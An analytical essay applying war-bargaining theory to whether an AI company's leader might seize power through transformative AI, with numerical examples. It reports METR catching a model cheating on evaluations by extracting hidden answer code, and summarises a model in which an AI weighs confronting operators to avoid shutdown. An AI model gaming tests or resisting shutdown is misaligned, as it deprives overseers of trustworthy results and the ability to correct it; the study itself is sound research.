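Goldstein's third reason matters least here, because the leader and the government's experts are human and use similar methods. They can still disagree, as experts on AI do, but Fearon would attribute this to limits on people's reasoning rather than to private information. Goldstein also warns that humans may be overconfident because they think of AI systems as docile tools. Officials could make a similar mistake about a company leader, since they are used to companies that obey the law.

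METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, encountered the measurement problem in June when it tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

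METR's estimate therefore depended on how it treated the cheating. The time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others, partly because of test scores that OpenAI had shared.

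OpenAI gave METR unusual access, including to the model's raw reasoning, and may also have been unsure about the model's limits, so this uncertainty does not show that the company knew the true answer and hid it. The terms of the evaluation are better evidence of an information gap. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed and approved the report before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but also that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

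The gap is wider for unreleased models. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model that it has neither named nor released. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, but not the prompts. In September, OpenAI had said only that the model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems, without naming them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* adds that OpenAI expanded these tests because its existing mathematics benchmarks had become too easy, and that it has given no release date.

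Outsiders are still assessing the quality of the results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Computers can check the logic of a proof written in a formal language, but only about 42% of the main results have a formal version so far.

OpenAI had published results before this from a model that the public could not use. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* mentions a conjecture that an unreleased model disproved in May. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI on 1 August as saying that the ten advances came from "an internal version of Astra, our next major model". He noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried without success. OpenAI released the public version of Astra in September.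 Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Google had also announced mathematical advances.

These cases show that a company can know for weeks or months about abilities that outsiders cannot test. They do not show a leader hiding its strength, since OpenAI was eager to publicize the results, and skill in mathematics is weak evidence of anyone's chance of seizing control. But outsiders learned about the unreleased models only because OpenAI chose to tell them, and it could have kept quiet about an ability that was likely to alarm the government.

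### When learning more makes conflict likelier

Emery-Xu and colleagues built a model of technology races in which openness can be dangerous. Two states compete to build a powerful technology, such as advanced AI. Each starts with a research capability, x, and chooses how safely to work, s, on a scale from 0 to 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance is x − s. The state with the better performance is more likely to win, and the race's "decisiveness" determines how much a small lead matters. The winner then uses the technology, which goes well with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts both states equally. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and something in between if its rival wins safely. The more hostile the states are, the less the loser gets.

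They compared three situations. In the first, neither state knows even its own capability; in the second, each knows only its own; and in the third, both capabilities are public. The first is always at least as safe as the second, because a state that doesn't know its own capability can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would help it.

When capabilities are public, states that discover a wide gap compete less, but states that discover they are close sacrifice safety to get ahead. If even the smallest lead guarantees victory, the stronger state's safety level equals its lead in capability divided by the level of hostility, up to a maximum of 1. With hostility at 0.9, a lead of 0.45 produces a safety level of 0.5, but a lead of 0.09 produces only 0.1. Overall, public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive.

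The danger in this model is an accident rather than a fight, so its results do not show how likely a leader is to attempt a seizure. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that bargaining over shares is the right way to think about such races, because the winner's gains could be very large and sudden. But their model is relevant to rival companies, which are part of the rest of society. If a company revealed its capabilities to everyone, its competitors might learn that they were close behind and take more risks to catch up. A confidential disclosure to the government could correct the government's beliefs without encouraging competitors to take those risks.

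Powell's more basic objection to explaining conflict by missing information is that some opponents would fight even if fully informed about each other, so learning more can make war more likely. He also thinks missing information poorly explains long civil wars. After a few years of fighting, both sides usually understand each other's abilities and determination well, yet many civil wars last much longer. Of the 123 that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten.

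Powell's other example is Britain's growing willingness to fight Hitler as it learned what he wanted. He accepts that the events of 1939 fit an account in which Germany was the side with poor information, since Britain had given way over Czechoslovakia and Hitler may not have expected it to stand firm over Poland. But he finds it much harder to explain Germany's air offensive and invasion plans in the summer of 1940 this way, because by then Britain was plainly willing to fight. He denies only that private information can explain every war, not that it matters.

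Something similar could happen with a company leader. Suppose the rest of society knows that the leader is weak, with a 0.2 chance of success, but not whether the leader would keep to a settlement. If society concedes 0.16 to a trustworthy leader, it keeps 0.84. If it concedes the same to a leader who will use the time to become unstoppable and then take everything, it keeps nothing. Confronting the leader now is worth 0.64 to society. If society thinks there is a 10% chance that the leader is untrustworthy, conceding is worth 0.756 on average, so it will concede. If new evidence raises that chance to 50%, conceding is worth only 0.42, so it will fight. Measuring the leader's present strength more accurately would not change this, because society already knows how strong the leader is.

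## Promises that fail when power shifts

A commitment problem can arise when the balance of strength is about to change. A settlement over transformative AI would have to last for years, and the leader's chance of winning a fight could change a great deal in that time. The leader may weaken within a year if rivals catch up or the government builds better defences. The leader may instead grow stronger if the company's AI improves faster than anyone's ability to control it. Either shift can give the side that is losing strength a reason to fight now.

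### A leader whose lead is fading

A simplified version of Powell's set-up shows when a declining leader would fight. Suppose transformative AI yields one unit of value in each period, and both sides value a unit next period as much as δ units today. If δ is 0.9, the whole stream is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − δ) = 10. The leader's chance of winning a fight is p₁ in the first period, then falls to p₂ and stays there. The winner takes the whole stream, less the fraction d that the fight destroys.

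By fighting now, the leader can expect p₁(1 − d)/(1 − δ). If the leader settles instead, the most that the rest of society can hand over today is the whole of today's flow, which is 1. From the next period on, society only has to match what the weakened leader could get by fighting, p₂(1 − d)/(1 − δ). It could promise more, but it would later gain by breaking that promise, and the leader knows this. The best settlement the leader can count on is therefore worth 1 + δp₂(1 − d)/(1 − δ). Comparing the two values and multiplying by 1 − δ shows that the leader prefers a seizure when

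(p₁ − δp₂)(1 − d) > 1 − δ.

Suppose δ is 0.9, a fight destroys a fifth of the value (d = 0.2), and the leader's chance of winning is 0.6 today. If that chance will fall to 0.1, the left side is 0.408 and the right side is 0.1, so the leader fights. Seizure is worth 4.8 units to the leader, while the best credible settlement is worth only 1.72. The leader would still fight if doing so destroyed about 80% of the value. If the leader's chance will fall only to 0.55, the left side is 0.084, and a deal holds. The leader can then expect 3.96 from later periods, so receiving 0.84 of today's flow brings the total to 4.8, the value of seizure.

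Under the larger fall, both sides would prefer many deals to a fight. If they split every period's flow equally, each would get 5 units, while a fight gives the leader 4.8 and the rest of society 3.2. But once the leader's chance of winning has fallen to 0.1, society can offer 0.08 per period instead of 0.5, and the leader will accept because fighting would be worth no more. The equal split therefore fails, even though both sides prefer it to fighting and neither has misjudged the other.

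This version assumes that society keeps everything that later peace saves. Powell's condition is harder to satisfy, because it holds only if even the most generous promise that society would have no reason to break fails to prevent a fight. Society will always insist on what it could get by fighting, but it might let the leader have the rest. The right side of the condition then becomes 1 − δ + δd, or 0.28 in the example. The table compares the two versions, with a seizure worth 4.8 units in every case.

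| Leader's later chance of winning (p₂) | Best deal if society keeps what peace saves | Best deal if the leader keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 4.96 | 6.76 |
| 0.40 | 3.88 | 5.68 |
| 0.10 | 1.72 | 3.52 |

A fall to 0.1 leads to a seizure in the first version, and also in the second if a fight destroys less than about 29% of the value. A fall to 0.4 leads to a seizure only if the leader expects society to drive a hard bargain later. So a society that wants to prevent a seizure has a reason to build a reputation for treating weakened opponents well.

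Punishment does less to prevent a fight here than it did when the leader's strength was constant. Suppose a failed attempt reduces the leader's payoff by 0.8 units. This lowers the value of fighting today from 4.8 to 4.48, but it lowers the value of fighting later much more, from 0.8 to 0.08, because a weak leader is far more likely to fail. Society can therefore offer less in later periods, and the best deal in the first version falls from 1.72 to 1.07. The penalty makes a seizure slightly more attractive compared with settling. The penalty would have to be about 9.5 units to deter the leader, which is nearly the value of the entire stream.

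Liu and Wen reach a similar result for two states in a trade dispute in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021). In their model, each side bears a fixed cost for fighting whether it wins or loses, and the rising side makes the offers. An efficient peace is possible only if the declining side's cost of war exceeds what it would lose by waiting.

### Why patience makes the problem worse

In this model, patience makes peace harder to keep, even though patient people care more about the damage that a fight would do for years afterwards. If δ were 0.5, the whole stream would be worth 2 units and today's flow would be half of it. Even if the leader's chance of success were about to fall from 0.6 to 0.1, a deal would hold, because a settlement could be worth up to 1.08 units to the leader and a seizure only 0.96. If δ were 0.99, the stream would be worth 100 units and today's flow would be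 only 1% of it. Even a fall from 0.6 to 0.55 would then lead to a seizure, which would be worth 48 units to the leader, compared with 44.56 for the best deal.

Today's flow is the only thing society can give a leader without relying on a promise. That can satisfy an impatient leader before power shifts, but a patient leader is harder to satisfy because they care mostly about the future. This effect has a limit if society is willing to let the leader keep what later peace saves. Then, however patient the two sides are, a single fall in strength leads to a fight only if it exceeds d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the value that a fight destroys. If a fight destroys a fifth of the value, the threshold is 0.25.

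The value of δ depends on the length of a period as well as on the leader's patience. A leader who values a unit next year at 0.95 units today values a unit in three months at almost 0.99. If power can shift within three months, society can offer only three months of the stream before the leader weakens, worth about 1.3% of the whole. People of ordinary patience would therefore behave like very patient people if AI progressed quickly enough.

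A large upfront payment would ease the problem, because the leader would not have to trust anyone to keep paying. In the main example, the leader needs 3.08 units on top of what a credible settlement provides. If society could raise that amount today, for example by borrowing against later flows, it would keep 5.2 units in total instead of the 3.2 it expects from a fight.

The payment must also be durable. A bank balance that the government can freeze, or shares that it can confiscate, is only another promise. A leader who wants influence is harder to compensate durably than one who wants money, since influence usually depends on other people continuing to respect it. Granting the leader real power would also change the leader's chance of winning, which creates a problem that the next section discusses.

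### Coups, civil wars and parties about to lose office

Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, found the same mechanism in several models of domestic politics. In each model, two sides divide a stream of benefits but cannot bind themselves to future divisions. Either side can accept a loss and use some form of power to lock in a share, and the share it could lock in changes over time.

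The economists Acemoglu and Robinson modelled a country in which a rich elite and a poor majority compete for control. When the poor are in power, they set the taxes, and the rich can respond with a coup. A coup destroys part of that period's income, so it is worthwhile only in bad times, such as a severe recession, when there is less income to lose. The poor would like to prevent a coup by lowering taxes during the recession. But they cannot set taxes below zero, and the rich know that the poor will raise taxes again once the recession ends, so the tax cut may not be enough. If it isn't, the rich mount a coup while they can. When the rich are in power and times are bad, they give up control to avoid a revolution, so the country swings between democracy and authoritarian rule.

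Fearon described a similar problem in civil wars. A government that is usually strong becomes weak for a while and offers a rebel region more self-rule to keep the peace. The rebels expect the government to take back what it gave once it recovers, so they fight while it is weak. The leader's position is closer to that of these rebels than to that of a state in a war between states, since the government is normally far stronger and both sides expect it to be again. A government unprepared for a sudden advance in AI might be temporarily weak in the same way. A leader would then have little reason to trust concessions the government made before recovering.

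Powell's third case involves no violence. The political scientist de Figueiredo found that a party in office protects its policies with cumbersome procedures, even though these make the policies work less well, when it is unlikely to hold office again. Its opponents could otherwise reverse the policies once they took power. Powell thinks the direct evidence for the mechanism is strongest in this case. In state legislatures, for example, fiscal conservatives in a weak political position were significantly more likely than those in a strong one to propose a line-item veto, which lets the executive strike individual items from a budget.

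The third case also suggests that a fading leader has options between settling and seizing control. A company could use its temporary strength to sign long contracts or win legal protections that later governments would find hard to undo. Such arrangements would be much less damaging than a fight. Whether they would satisfy the leader depends on how much they protect it and how easily a determined government could override them.

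Powell's models take the power shift as given, and he acknowledged that they don't explain what causes it. A party's power can collapse after an election, but it is harder to see how the military balance between two states could change that quickly. He suspected that differences in economic growth were too small to cause wars in this way.

AI might shift power faster than ordinary growth. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. One country could then gain a decisive lead over its rivals very quickly. They also report the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production before they change anything. If the sceptics are right, a company could be far ahead in research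 for some time without becoming much better able to win a fight.

A slow shift in power can still prevent a deal. Suppose δ is 0.95, so the whole stream is worth 20 units, and the leader's chance of winning falls by 0.1 in each of five periods, from 0.6 to 0.1. A single fall of 0.1 would not prevent a deal if society let the leader keep the value saved by avoiding a fight. But after five falls, society could get 14.4 of the remaining 20 units by fighting, so it would not accept less. Even if society gave the leader the entire flow for the first five periods and all but 14.4 units of what remained, the leader would receive only 8.86 units in today's terms, less than the 9.6 it could expect from seizing control at the start. A deal therefore depends on how far the leader's position will decline before society can give it enough to make up for the loss, and several small declines can add up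 to as much as one sudden decline.

Bargaining can also fail when the leader's decline is uncertain. If the leader's chance of winning is equally likely to fall from 0.6 to 0.1 or to stay at 0.6, it averages 0.35 next period. In the original example with δ at 0.9, fighting now would be worth 4.8 units to the leader. The best deal would be worth only 3.52 if society kept what later peace saved, so the leader would fight. If the leader kept those savings, the best deal would be worth up to 5.32, which is enough to make a deal possible.

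### The fear of being sidelined

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a scenario by AI Futures Project, describes a fictional chief executive with this kind of motive. He founded his company to cure cancer and slow climate change. By July 2027, he believes that superintelligence is close and that the government doesn't yet understand what is coming. He expects it to panic when it does, and he thinks it might nationalize his company, regulate it out of existence or misuse its AI for political ends. He wants a good future for humanity, but he also likes being in control, and both motives lead him to conclude that the government must not push him aside.

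A month later, calls for oversight are growing and the leader feels that he is losing his chance to act. He decides to secure control of the company's AI first and work out afterwards whether and how to use it. So he never really compares a seizure with a settlement. He takes a step that stops his position from weakening, which seems to him a smaller decision than taking over the world. A leader could reach the point of seizing control through several such steps without ever deciding to fight.

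As the chief executive feared, the president in the story then places the company under a committee of officials and company representatives. The chief executive keeps a seat on it but loses his special access and much of his open influence. As a precedent, AI Futures Project mentions Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. He lost his security clearance once the government no longer needed him and he had begun to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons.

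No one in the scenario offers the chief executive a deal, and it's hard to see what the government could have offered. A president could promise to leave him in charge, but that president or the next could break the promise with a single order. His value to the government would also fall as more people learned to do without him.

The scenario illustrates a motive but isn't evidence that real leaders have it, because AI Futures Project assumes from the start that the scenario's chief executive is hungry for power and will take over if he can. The project's team members put the probability that a chief executive would use AI to become a dictator at between 2% and 20%, if AI systems don't take over first.

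A settlement that is good for the company can still be bad for the person who runs it. Powell's 2006 paper models a country in which one faction holds power and must share the country's resources with another. If winning a war would make the ruling faction more likely to stay in power, it may choose war even when a peaceful settlement would leave the country as a whole better off. The other faction would promise the rulers enough to keep the peace, but once in power it would have no reason to keep that promise.

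The same calculation applies to a leader who might lose control of the company. Suppose that whoever runs the company gets 0.9 of its share of the prize, and that a leader who loses the position gets 0.1. Suppose also that, in a single period, the company has a 0.6 chance of winning a fight, fighting destroys 0.2 of the prize, and the leader has a 0.9 chance of staying in charge after a victory. Fighting is then worth about 0.39 to the leader. If the leader were equally likely to stay in charge after a settlement, they would accept one that gave the company a share of at least 0.48. If their chance of staying in charge after a settlement were only 0.3, the company would need a share of about 1.16, which is more than the entire prize. The rest of society would concede at most 0.68, so no offer to the company could then prevent a seizure.

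A personal payment of 0.40 would be enough for the leader if the leader trusted that it would be paid, and society would save a great deal by paying it. A government that plans to take over a leading AI company should therefore consider what the company's chief executive will have left afterwards.

### A leader who is growing stronger

When the leader's strength is rising, the rest of society loses by waiting. Suppose the leader has a 0.1 chance of winning today and will have a 0.6 chance from the next period on, with δ at 0.9 and d at 0.2 as before. Confronting the leader today is worth 7.2 units to society. If society waits, it can get at most all of today's flow and 0.52 of every later flow, since the stronger leader will demand 0.48. This is worth 5.68 units, so society should confront the leader before the leader becomes strong.

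The leader would like to prevent this with a promise. If they could commit to taking only 0.2 of each period's flow forever, they would get 2 units instead of the 0.8 they expect from an early fight, and society would get 8 instead of 7.2. But a leader who could later demand 0.48 would have no reason to stop at 0.2, even if the promise was sincere.

The argument is familiar from writing about states. A country with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore any treaty it had signed earlier, because nobody could punish it. Its rivals might accept it developing powerful AI if it were certain to share the benefits, but they have only its promise. They may therefore be tempted to start a preventive war against its AI programme.

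Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that states would attack a rival to stop it from developing superintelligent AI. The technology is still theoretical, and policymakers with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a rival's programme. The two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over activity that appears harmless. But Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. A government might take that risk again if it could see that a rival's AI was improving itself rapidly.

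Some of these doubts are much weaker when a government faces a company on its own territory. The company has no nuclear weapons, and officials can send inspectors or obtain a court order instead of bombing a data centre. Intervening early would therefore destroy less than a war between states, which makes it more attractive. Disbelief is still an obstacle, perhaps a greater one, because the company pays taxes, employs voters and appears to be doing nothing wrong. In the model, a government that expects the leader's chance to rise only from 0.1 to 0.15 gets 8.92 units by waiting and has no reason to intervene.

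Governments also have milder options than stopping a company altogether. Liu and Wen cite a model by Schram (2021) in which a declining state avoids a full war by starting low-level conflicts that slow its rival's rise. A government might similarly limit computing power, delay new data centres or carry out repeated inspections. If such measures held the leader's future chance to 0.3 instead of 0.6, waiting would be worth 7.84 units to society instead of 5.68. Confronting the leader at once is worth 7.2, so waiting would be better as long as the restraint used up less than 0.64 units.

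The rising side may also hold itself back. In Liu and Wen's model, a rising state can make the market between the two states more valuable by removing trade barriers. If it removes them too early, the declining state has more to gain from fighting while it is still strong, so the rising state may prefer to keep some barriers until it has grown stronger. Both sides lose some trade in the meantime, but they avoid a worse loss. Liu and Wen think this helps explain why relations between the United States and China were fairly calm before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and why a trade war began in 2018 after trade had expanded enormously.

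Their explanation depends on a war leaving the market's barriers in place permanently. Something similar could happen if a government took over an AI company too early and the people who knew how to finish the technology left. Suppose the takeover froze the technology at half its potential value. Acting early would then be worth 3.6 units to society instead of 7.2. Waiting would be worth 5.18, even if today's flow were also halved, so the government would wait. The leader would then become strong, as the government feared, and claim almost half of the later flows. Holding the technology back would protect the leader from a takeover but weaken the rest of society's bargaining position.

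Liu and Wen also cite Krainin and colleagues (2022), who found that opening capital markets to rival states can solve the commitment problem, possibly because a state can then buy a stake in the growth it fears. A government could likewise buy shares in an AI company while the company's prospects were still uncertain, and gain as it grew. The shares would protect the government only as long as courts could make the company honour them.

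Even if the leader's strength never changed, a government might tire of guarding against a seizure. Powell pointed out that most models of war treat deterrence as free, whereas states must pay for their armies every year. He quoted a letter President Eisenhower wrote in 1953, when the Soviet Union did not yet have a large nuclear force. Eisenhower seems to have thought that the United States could deter a Soviet attack, but he feared that the cost of doing so indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government".

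In the leader's case, suppose society could hold the leader to a lawful share of 0.05 for ever, but only by spending a quarter of every period's flow on security, which would leave it 0.70 per period. If the leader had a 0.1 chance of winning, an immediate confrontation would be worth 0.72 per period to society, so it would prefer to fight a leader it could deter for ever. If a government can monitor a company cheaply, deterrence is the better choice, and the government has much less reason to remove the company's leader.

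Each side's fear can also strengthen the other's. A company leader who expects the government to intervene next year also expects their own chance of winning to fall, even if the company's AI is improving rapidly. This gives the leader a reason to act now, and a government that understands this has a reason to intervene sooner. This can happen even if neither side wants a fight. The danger is greatest when moving first brings an additional advantage.

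### Does a short lead make a seizure more likely?

If a company expects to lose its lead within months, its leader could be more eager to act before then, but such a short lead may also be too small to win with. In AI Futures Project's scenario, the company is three to six months ahead of its American rivals, which the essay describes as a commanding lead. The essay adds that if several companies were close together, one group would find it harder to act alone against the government and the public.

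In the model, these two effects are the size of the coming fall and the starting chance, p₁. A leader can't lose more strength than they have. With δ at 0.9 and d at 0.2, a leader whose present chance of winning is below 0.125 will always settle for today's flow, even if that chance will fall to zero next period, because a seizure is worth less than 1 unit. The most dangerous leader has a good chance of winning now but expects to lose it soon.

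A lead of a few months gives a company more strength when AI progress is faster. If AI systems improved as much in three months as they used to in three years, a company three months ahead might be able to do things nobody else could resist. But seizing control takes time. If rivals caught up before the leader had secured control, they could help the government resist, so the leader would be less likely to succeed than the size of its lead suggested. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues argue that espionage could also make any advantage short-lived.

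AI could make seizing control less destructive, which would give a leader with a modest, temporary advantage a reason to act that they would otherwise lack. When a fight destroys a fifth of the value at stake, a generous enough settlement can prevent a seizure unless the leader's chance of winning is about to fall by more than 0.25. When a fight destroys only a twentieth, a fall of just over 0.05 can be enough to cause a seizure if both sides are very patient.

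It also matters whether the company expects to regain the lead. In de Figueiredo's model, as Powell describes it, two parties that each expect to return to office can agree not to overturn each other's policies. Either would lose by breaking the agreement, because the other could retaliate once it returned to office. A party that doubts it will ever return has much less reason to trust the arrangement. AI companies that often overtake one another might show similar restraint, but only if each expects the competition to continue. The threat of retaliation would not restrain a leader that thinks the current lead will be the last one, or that a successful seizure would prevent any retaliation.

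## Surprise, and concessions that weaken one side

Power can also shift in a single day if one side attacks before the other is ready. First-strike advantage is how much attacking first raises a side's chance of winning. Fearon illustrates it with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather leave the other alone than risk an open gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust a promise of peace. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often keep their agreements by punishing anyone who cheats, but that doesn't work here because the gunslinger who was cheated would be dead.

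Suppose the leader would win with probability 0.5 by moving first but 0.05 if the government moved first, and that a fight would destroy a fifth of the prize (d = 0.2). By moving first, the leader can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, so it needs a share of at least 0.40 to hold back. The government, acting for the rest of society, can expect 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 by moving first, so it will concede at most 0.24. Whatever division they agreed on, at least one of them would do better by attacking first.

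More generally, let p_first be the leader's chance of winning by moving first, and p_second the leader's chance if the government does. The leader needs p_first(1 − d), and the government will concede up to p_second(1 − d) + d. No division can hold by itself when

(p_first − p_second)(1 − d) > d.

The left side is the value of surprise (0.36 in the example), and the right side is the loss from fighting (0.2). With the same chances of winning, peace can hold only if a fight destroys at least about 31% of the prize.

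| Fraction destroyed (d) | Least that the leader accepts | Most that the government concedes | Divisions that hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.10 | None |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.24 | None |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.43 |

AI that made a seizure less destructive would therefore make surprise more dangerous.

Powell stresses that in such cases some deals are still better for both sides than fighting. The leader's 0.40 and the government's 0.76 add up to more than the whole prize, but only one side can move first. If each were equally likely to do so, the leader would expect 0.22 from a fight and the rest of society 0.58. Both would prefer a deal that gave the leader 0.30. But each side could do better still by breaking the deal without warning, so it would not enforce itself.

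Powell shows that this is another case of a rapid power shift. A leader who keeps negotiating gives the government a chance to strike, and a strike would cut the leader's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.05. The condition above assumes that both sides value the next period almost as much as the present one, which is reasonable if the next period begins only a few days later, when the other side answers an offer.

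A leader who dislikes risk is easier to satisfy. With the square-root preferences from the earlier examples, an even chance of winning 0.8 is worth the same as a guaranteed 0.20, so any share between 0.20 and 0.24 would keep the peace. If the leader were risk-neutral, no division would keep the peace unless the penalty for failure were at least 0.32 of the prize. In both cases the leader would still need much more than the lawful share of 0.05.

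### Does surprise alone cause fights?

Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the value of attacking first, but they had lived at peace for years with the same military technology. Surprise became a concern only late in the crisis, and attacking first also had serious political disadvantages. He thought it more plausible that the advantage of surprise narrows the bargaining range, which makes other problems worse. In 1914, it meant that a few moves intended to show resolve were enough to commit both sides to war.

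The political disadvantages of striking first would also matter to a company leader and a government. A government that arrested a chief executive without good evidence might lose public support, and a leader who struck first would find it hard to claim self-defence. But the years of peace before 1914 are less reassuring about AI, because the value of surprise could change as quickly as the technology.

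Attackers can also have advantages that do not create this commitment problem. If the only advantage is that attacking takes fewer resources than defending, the bargaining range narrows, but Fearon found that there is still some division neither side would fight to change. If new weapons make stalemate less likely and total victory or total defeat more likely, war may even become less attractive to states that care most about survival. Similarly, a leader might be more cautious if a failed attempt to seize control would certainly end in prison than if it might end in a compromise.

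Even when a division can hold, fear of an attack may lead to a fight. Suppose a fight destroys 0.4 of the prize and the two sides have agreed on a share of 0.35 for the leader and 0.65 for the rest of society. The leader would get only 0.30 by attacking first, and the rest of society would get only 0.57 by doing the same, so neither wants to attack a peaceful opponent. But a leader who expects an attack tomorrow would get 0.30 by attacking today and only 0.03 by waiting. Fearon thought two states could easily solve this problem by talking if it were their only problem. A leader and a government might find it harder, because both have reasons to hide their preparations.

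### An AI that faces shutdown

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, studies a similar problem between an AI and the operators who can shut it down. In each period the AI receives a fixed reward, but the operators may shut it down permanently. It can instead confront them once, at some loss to itself, and then run with no risk of shutdown.

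Suppose the AI values each period at 99% of the one before and has a 1% chance of shutdown per period. Cooperation is then worth about 50 periods' reward in today's terms, and confrontation is worth 99 before subtracting its cost. The AI gains by confronting its operators if doing so costs less than about 49 periods' reward. If it valued each period at 90% of the one before and faced a 10% chance of shutdown per period, the limit would be about 3.7.

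Saklakov then lets the operators choose whether to trust the AI or shut it down first, while the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. If the AI would lose by confronting operators who trust it, there is a peaceful equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. If the AI would gain, the operators have a reason to shut it down before it acts, which leads to conflict. Saklakov likens this to a security dilemma, which has both a peaceful and a violent equilibrium, so two sides that could live in peace may still fight because each expects the other to attack.

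In Saklakov's model, the AI's only reason to fight is the possibility of shutdown. If its operators could promise never to shut it down, the AI would lose something by confronting them and gain nothing. But the chance of shutdown in the model stays the same even when the operators choose to trust the AI. This makes peace look harder to achieve than it would be if their trust were credible.

A company leader who expects the government to remove them is in a similar position but, unlike the AI in the model, might fail. Suppose failure leaves the leader with nothing and success only makes their present position permanent. With the first set of numbers, an attempt would be worthwhile only with a better than even chance of success, even before counting any losses from the attempt itself. A leader who expected to gain much more from success would accept worse odds.

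The model's two players also cannot make each other offers. The operators can trust the AI or attack it, but they can't give it a larger share to keep the peace, so the model has no bargaining range. It leaves out everyone else, but a company leader also has to consider employees, directors, courts and rival companies. Courts that punished whichever side attacked first could act as the central enforcer that Fearon's states lack. Rivals might help the government stop the leader, or gain from a fight that weakened both.

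More players could also make peace harder. Saklakov suggests, without proving it, that one AI with a reason to seize power could be enough to start a wider conflict. Groups of people might also compete to control an AI because each feared what the others would do with it.

### Bargaining over the means of fighting

Two sides that fear a surprise attack could agree to make such an attack harder. On 30 July 1914, the French prime minister ordered troops to withdraw ten kilometres from the German border. Chadefaux (2011) gives this as an example in *Bargaining over power* of states negotiating over the sources of their strength as well as disputed territory. Germany still declared war on France four days later.

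In Chadefaux's basic model, shifts in power never cause war if two states can divide their military resources as freely as the territory they are bargaining over. A rising state can give up enough of its future strength that its rival no longer fears it. He argues that such bargains can fail when third parties or domestic politics make them too damaging, or when one state cares more about the future than the other. The basic model also assumes that weapons bring no direct benefit and that territory brings no military strength. Control of AI could bring both wealth and military strength, so dividing the wealth might also change who would win a fight.

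Suppose the government wants the leader to surrender the company's computing power and its model weights, the numbers that training produces and that a model needs to run. The surrender would lower the leader's chance of winning a fight from 0.4 to 0.1. With d = 0.2, a fight is worth 0.32 to the leader before the surrender and 0.08 afterwards. If the government promises the leader a share of 0.35 in return, both sides would gain, because the leader would get 0.35 instead of 0.32 and the rest of society would keep 0.65 instead of the 0.48 it could expect from a fight. But after the surrender, the government can cut the leader's share to 0.08 and the leader can do no better by fighting, so a leader who foresees this will refuse the deal.

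The promise would be safer if the leader kept the computing power and weights, because society could not cut the share below 0.32 without provoking a fight. But if the leader's strength is growing, society may not be willing to let the leader keep them.

Concessions to the leader can cause the same problem in reverse. Suppose the leader has a 0.2 chance of winning and a lawful share of 0.05, but will keep the peace only if its share is at least 0.16. The government could make up the difference by giving the leader authority over public computing resources. If this raised the leader's chance of winning to 0.4, the leader could demand 0.32. Money would be safer, as long as the leader couldn't use it to buy the same strength.

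Fearon describes a similar fear in Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently because he thought he needed them to defend Leningrad. The Finnish government refused, partly because it believed he would use them to press for more. The Soviet Union attacked, and Fearon suggests that a war both sides wanted to avoid may have happened partly because Stalin could not credibly promise restraint.

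### Concessions in small steps

Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, found that concessions of this kind don't always end in a fight, even though the side that gives ground knows it will face further demands. In his model, two states redivide a territory in each period, and the land a state holds determines its chance of winning a war in the next. One state proposes each division, and the other accepts it or fights.

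War does not occur in this model if neither state loves risk, the states can divide the land as finely as they like, and a small transfer changes the odds of winning a war only slightly. The stronger state can demand a slice so small that its rival would rather give it up than fight, then do the same in the next period. Fearon calls this "salami tactics".

In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the land. Suppose δ is 0.9, holding all the land for one period is worth 1 unit, and war would cost the threatened state 2 units. The other state can then take 2% of the land in each period. A threatened state that began with half the land would lose all of it in 25 periods without a war. If land had no effect on strength, the threatened state would give up 20% of the land at once and nothing more. Fear of later demands therefore slows its concessions but doesn't prevent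 them.

If a small transfer greatly changes the odds of winning when the two states are nearly equal, each loss makes the next demand harder to resist, and the weaker state loses almost everything. Otherwise, the concessions lead to a stable division. This suggests that a leader might gain control of transformative AI without ever attempting a seizure. If a slight advantage in computing power had a large effect on who would win, a government could give up control in small steps, none of which seemed worth a fight.

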